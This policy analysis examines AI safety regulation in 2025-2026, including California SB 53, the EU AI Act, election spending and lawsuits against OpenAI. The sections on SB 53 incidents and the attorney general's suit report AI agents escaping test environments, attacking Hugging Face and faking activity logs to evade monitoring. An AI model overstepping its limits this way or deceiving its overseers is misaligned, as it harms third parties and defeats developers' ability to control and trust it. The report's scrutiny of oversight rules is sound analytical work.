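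Refusing to sign the code was less useful because developers were split. Once most leading companies had accepted it, Meta could hardly argue that nobody could comply. OpenAI cited its signature when it argued in Sacramento against separate Californian duties.

Opponents had more success with a different part of the Act, the duties for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment and credit scoring. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission at first refused, but in November it proposed postponing these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states settled on those dates in May 2026.

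The companies had a good practical argument for delay, because the technical standards that would tell them how to comply were late. But delay also gives opponents more time to weaken the duties before anyone has to follow them. The postponement did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which had already begun in August 2025. EU rules therefore protected frontier safety better than they protected job applicants, whose protections had not yet taken effect.

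### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides also tried to change who makes the rules through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, which advocates light federal regulation in place of state laws, started in August 2025 and was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. It raised $125 million that year, mainly from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It has separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

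Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. One of its groups, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, a frontier developer, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. A senior OpenAI executive was a prominent funder of the side that wanted less regulation.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
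|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

NDTV Profit published these figures when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. On their face, they suggest that the industry's network was much more effective even though it spent less.

But Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning, and eight who each have an even chance, can expect about 43 victories even if its money has no effect. A high win rate may only mean that a group is good at picking favourites. Measuring its influence would require knowing how many of the winners would have lost without the money, or how they vote afterwards.

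The competitive races are more informative, and most of the network's candidates in them lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relays an analysis by *WIRED*. The network spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. These losses don't show that the money was useless, since 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans in general.

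Spending on primaries offers a better return, because in a safe seat the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections. In the spring, shortly before Obernolte released his preemption draft, Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that he was among Leading the Future's beneficiaries. He was already a leading supporter of a national framework, so the donation is better evidence that the network wanted to keep him in office than that it influenced his actions.

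The network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future's best-known victory was in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. It began campaigning against Alex Bores in November 2025, while the RAISE Act was still awaiting Hochul's signature, and spent more than $8 million. He was the only candidate it opposed, and Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes the campaign as an attempt to warn other politicians. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026 by about four points.

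Leading the Future's spending against Bores does not explain the result well. Groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million for Bores, over twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher also had at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg and endorsements from the retiring congressman and from Hochul, for whom he had worked. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote, so he became a stronger candidate during the campaign against him. The attacks brought him national attention and a great deal of money.

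Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI camp.

The victory also damaged the network. Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million after an outcry from OpenAI employees over the Bores race. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Bores's defeat may still have frightened some legislators without this becoming public, since politicians who decide not to sponsor a bill rarely announce it. But others could see that legislators who wrote comparable laws had done well. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

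Public opinion probably limited the money's effect. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The second question combined AI with data centres, and many voters were angry about electricity bills, which have little to do with frontier safety. Still, these results give members of Congress less reason to fear industry advertisements.

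### Vetoes, concessions and pressure

In most of these contests the decisive opponent was somebody who could say no alone.

| Contest | Who could stop it | Main concession | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Governor | Frontier Model Division removed | Veto |
| SB 53 | Governor | No shutdown duty or audits | Law |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Governor | Commission and state standards removed | Law, with voluntary audits |
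| RAISE Act | Governor | Lower fines, no prohibition on release | Law |
| Federal preemption | Senate; from January also a Democratic House | Ten years cut to three, then a floor | No statute by early December 2026 |
| EU code of practice | No single developer | Fewer compulsory risks | In use, without Meta |
| EU high-risk duties | Parliament and member states | Later dates | Postponed |

Wiener's 2024 concessions won cautious support from Anthropic but failed to satisfy Newsom, who vetoed the bill. SB 53 followed the findings of a report Newsom had requested, and the RAISE Act became law on terms Hochul had negotiated. Concessions worked when they were made to the governor. Each time, they removed similar provisions (powers to act before harm occurs, large penalties and compulsory outside checks) and left mostly disclosure requirements.

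Passing a new law requires many parties to agree, which usually favours industry. In the preemption fight this favoured the states, because the companies were the ones asking for a new law, and the coalition against them included Republicans who disliked interference from Washington. With a Democratic Congress, supporters of regulation are the ones seeking a new law, so the requirement favours industry again. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

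The incidents of July 2026 quickly changed OpenAI's requests, but it is harder to show that they changed a law. SB 813 passed the Senate before the incidents and lost its strongest provisions a month after them. The incidents may have had more effect on later steps, such as Newsom's order to speed up the work. OpenAI attributed its change of position to the rise in capabilities. The backlash against Brockman's donations and voters' growing hostility are also plausible causes, and the record is not enough to separate these causes.

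Anthropic's position changed at least as much. In 2024 it objected to enforcement before harm had occurred. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Amodei argued in June 2026 that government should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that fails safety tests, as regulators do with aircraft. SB 1047 would have given California a modest version of that power two years earlier. The later position is at least consistent with the earlier one, since Anthropic's stated objection in 2024 was that the technology was too immature for such rules.

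When developers disagreed about a rule, it was harder for any of them to call it unworkable. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and the signatures on the European code both had this effect. But no developer's support saved a provision that a governor wanted removed, and trade associations kept opposing bills after some of their most prominent members had accepted them.

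## What enacted rules have changed so far

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and is the only American law on frontier safety frameworks with a record to examine. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in 2027, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Most of the evidence on the effects of such laws therefore comes from California over eleven months.

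### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of training. Most of its duties fall on large developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

- publish and follow a framework that describes how it handles ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of models it uses internally;
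- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and say how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses;
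- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- refrain from punishing employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and give them an anonymous way to report it inside the company.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

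The statute does not set a safety level that models must meet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that companies have much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The checking is the weaker part so far. The emergency office reviews what companies send it, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a model and requires no outside audit.

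### How a company can still change its mind

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model before release. On March 1 it decides that the testing takes too long and deletes the promise. It has until March 31 to publish the revised framework and its reason for the change, which could be that competitors do no such testing. No official has to approve the change or find the reason convincing.

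If the same developer had released an untested model in February, while its promise was still in force, it would have broken its own framework and could face a penalty. A developer can therefore avoid a penalty by changing its framework before it acts. The law also allows a new rule in the framework to take effect up to 30 days before the developer publishes it. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, since the company promises to publish changes by the day they take effect.

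| | Before SB 53 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Having a framework | The company's choice | Compulsory for large developers |
| Weakening it | Allowed, with or without notice | Allowed, with the new text and a reason within 30 days |
| Breaking it | Damage to reputation, possibly a deception case | Also up to $1 million per violation |
| Serious incidents | The company decides whether to tell anyone | Defined incidents go to the state |
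| Risks from internal use | The company decides whether to tell anyone | Summaries of any assessments go to the state |

Twelve companies already had published frameworks by December 2025, so the law did not create the practice. Anthropic described the law as formalising steps that responsible developers already took, so that they could not abandon them "quietly later once models get more capable". That is a fair account of the revision rule, which can make a developer's retreat public but cannot prevent it.

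### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over compliance arose within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive called it the first to reach the High level for cyber risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to protect against harmful behavior by the model itself, such as deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

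OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can work independently for extended periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures and expert judgement. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked that autonomy and should have settled the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not find the text ambiguous.

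The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 was on public record by early December 2026. Even so, the law exposed OpenAI to possible fines and made it answer the complaint as a legal matter, whereas before January a critic could only accuse it of breaking its word. Drafting also matters, because a company bound by its own document does better in such a dispute if the document is vague. In this case, OpenAI was explaining what its own sentence had meant.

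### Whether companies write less when the text binds them

If every precise promise can lead to a penalty, careful lawyers will advise developers to make fewer of them, and the law could produce less detailed safety frameworks than the voluntary system did.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic now uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as what it calls its "voluntary safety policy". SB 53 presumably does not require Anthropic to keep a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements covers both documents, but a company that sincerely makes a promise and later breaks it has not necessarily made a false statement.

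The compliance framework covered at least as wide a range of risks as Anthropic's voluntary policy. It included cyberattacks, all four kinds of weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Two months later, Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and cyberattacks from the voluntary policy. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with nuclear and radiological weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight. Anthropic was therefore free to drop these risks from its voluntary policy, but could hardly leave them out of the framework that the statute governs.

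Anthropic's commitment to pause was in its voluntary policy rather than its compliance framework when the company removed it in February 2026. SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to remove it from the framework too, provided it published a justification, which it did anyway. Keeping the commitment outside the framework would have mattered more if a dangerous model had arrived while the commitment was in force, because Anthropic might then have broken it without breaching the framework.

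OpenAI separated its documents later. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for Californian and European requirements three and a half months after a Midas Project complaint that treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. The timing is consistent with the worry about legal exposure, but OpenAI had two sets of rules to satisfy by then, so it may have wanted a separate document anyway.

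Since SB 53 took effect, Anthropic has added regular Risk Reports and rules for outside review to its voluntary policy, and OpenAI has kept practices in its Preparedness Framework that go beyond the law. But KQED reported in July 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, which rates nine leading companies, had warned that many developers were quietly walking back safety commitments. If those commitments were outside the legal documents, SB 53 did not require the developers to explain the change. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have done more to sort their promises into binding and non-binding ones than to reduce the total. Both are among the developers friendliest to regulation, so others may behave differently.

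Standard wording may also make frameworks less varied. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the European code of practice, provides sample language and blank sections for a hypothetical developer. This helps a company that has never written a framework, but if two companies fill in the same template, outsiders will learn less about how their thinking differs.

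A duty to report can also discourage a company from assessing its risks. SB 53 requires summaries of "any" assessment of risks from internal use, but sets no minimum for how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that this gives companies a reason to assess less, or less rigorously, and suggest setting minimum requirements. Their practical concern resembles the theoretical result that a weak rule can lower safety.

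### The attack that did not count

The incident rules did not apply to the July attack on Hugging Face, which was their most serious test. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to disclose it.

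SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. Nobody was hurt in July, so only the fourth kind could apply, and an incident must meet several conditions to qualify under it.

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought this arguable, because nobody had yet said whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. A report by METR and Redwood Research in late August found that they had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the case considerably stronger.
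2. It happened outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. This was also arguably true. OpenAI was testing hacking skills at the time, but it had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.
3. It demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the hardest part to prove, since the attack caused little damage and a catastrophe means more than 50 dead or seriously injured people, or over $1 billion in losses.

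Under the last condition, a company has to report an incident only if it already demonstrates greater danger, but officials need the report to judge whether the incident points to greater danger. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report what is most likely to change the government's view of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. They accept that a wider duty to report should come with light paperwork, confidentiality and longer deadlines for less urgent cases.

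New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, which New York and Illinois define in the same words as California.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether developers are complying with the rest of SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Incident reports, summaries on internal use and employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. The exemption is reasonable because a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit, but it means that a year without news could reflect either good conduct or problems that were not made public.

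Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap, but SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. "Illusion" slightly overstates the problem, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach. But an engineer outside the safety team who sees something dangerous but not clearly illegal has weaker protection.

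### California turns to older law

California relied on laws that are not specific to AI when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the frontier developer OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but failed to follow its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI reportedly admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared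 to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The older law has smaller fines than SB 53 but offers a stronger remedy, the injunction. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once for each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. The court might instead count misleading statements or affected customers and reach a much larger total. The state also seeks injunctions, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for monetary penalties.

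Private groups can use the unfair competition law too. Four advocacy organisations had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it days earlier (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They could not have sought penalties under SB 53, because only the attorney general can. These cases support Dickinson's argument that general law can respond to dangers legislators did not foresee. But companies will learn what the law required of them only after years of litigation, if at all.

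### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York has opened registration for large developers ahead of January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

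The EU's AI Act applies more widely than any of these. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its training has used 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Meta, which refused to sign the code of practice, has the same duties under the Act as the companies that signed.

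Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets European officials share confidential information with other governments by agreement. American officials might therefore learn about an incident that no American law required the company to report.

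| Law | Start | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Companies must follow their published frameworks |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | Large fines, power to evaluate and withdraw models |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | 2027, audits from 2028 | Compulsory yearly audits |
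| SB 813, California | Criteria due May 2027 | Voluntary state credential for auditors |
| AB 1405, California | Registry due December 2027, compulsory from January 2029 | Independence rules for auditors |

### Auditors first, audits later

California's two audit laws regulate auditors but do not require companies to hire them. From January 1, 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register under AB 1405. According to Mondaq, an auditor may not review its own earlier work, have an interest that would impair its objectivity, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. The auditor must also keep its own records for ten years and report whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

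SB 813's higher credential goes to auditors that can show expertise in AI risk. A company has only a modest incentive to hire such an auditor, because an audit would not determine the outcome of a lawsuit over harm.

Newsom's September order, N-9-26, sets deadlines of May 1, 2027, for the credential's criteria and December 1, 2027, for the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). In the order, Newsom also asked experts how to strengthen SB 53, and their proposals, published on November 18, address many of its weak points. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they would shorten the incident deadline to 48 hours, widen the range of reportable incidents, protect contractors and former employees who blow the whistle, and have the state set baseline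 standards. They would also make independent testing compulsory and let the state order an emergency shutdown and restrict the use of AI in designing its successors.

The experts suggest that officials, rather than the companies, might assign auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies because they want to keep working with them. The proposal is not law, and legislators do not return to Sacramento until December 7.

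In September, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the three state laws, asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement and let third parties verify it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they did not regard the agreement as a substitute for government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

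### What the first official figures can add

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of critical incidents without naming companies, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the law's definitions still fit. This yearly review is a sensible guard against policy drift, since a more efficient developer could reach the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, but the legislature would still have to change the definition.

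The incident figures will be hard to interpret. If the first summary lists no incidents, readers will learn little about safety, because the Hugging Face attack would not have been on the list. If reports later increase, companies may be having more accidents or just reporting more of them. There is also no good comparison group. Researchers could compare chemical firms in Responsible Care with those that stayed outside it, but SB 53 covers nearly all the leading American developers at once, in a year when models improved sharply and a real attack gave companies their own reasons to change. OpenAI's stricter monitoring, for instance, came days or weeks after the attack and more than seven months after the law.

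### An order to withdraw two models

In the most forceful American intervention of 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, rather than a safety statute or a court order, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12. They returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. It also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

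No legislature could have moved so quickly. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature and another three to take effect, and New York's law will take effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. SB 53 also gives California no power to stop a release, so the state could not have used it to do the same thing. If a model were about to cause serious harm, a compulsory 19-day withdrawal might help more than any number of published frameworks.

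Under SB 53, a company knows it must publish a framework and follow it. But when Anthropic lost its two best products for almost three weeks, the government stated no criteria that would tell other developers which test result or missing safeguard would bring the same treatment, or what would end it. Their safest response is to ask officials before each release, as they would under a licensing law, but without published standards or a clear route of appeal. This gives officials considerable influence over when models are released, but much less over how companies test them. It also leaves room for favouritism, or at least suspicion of it.
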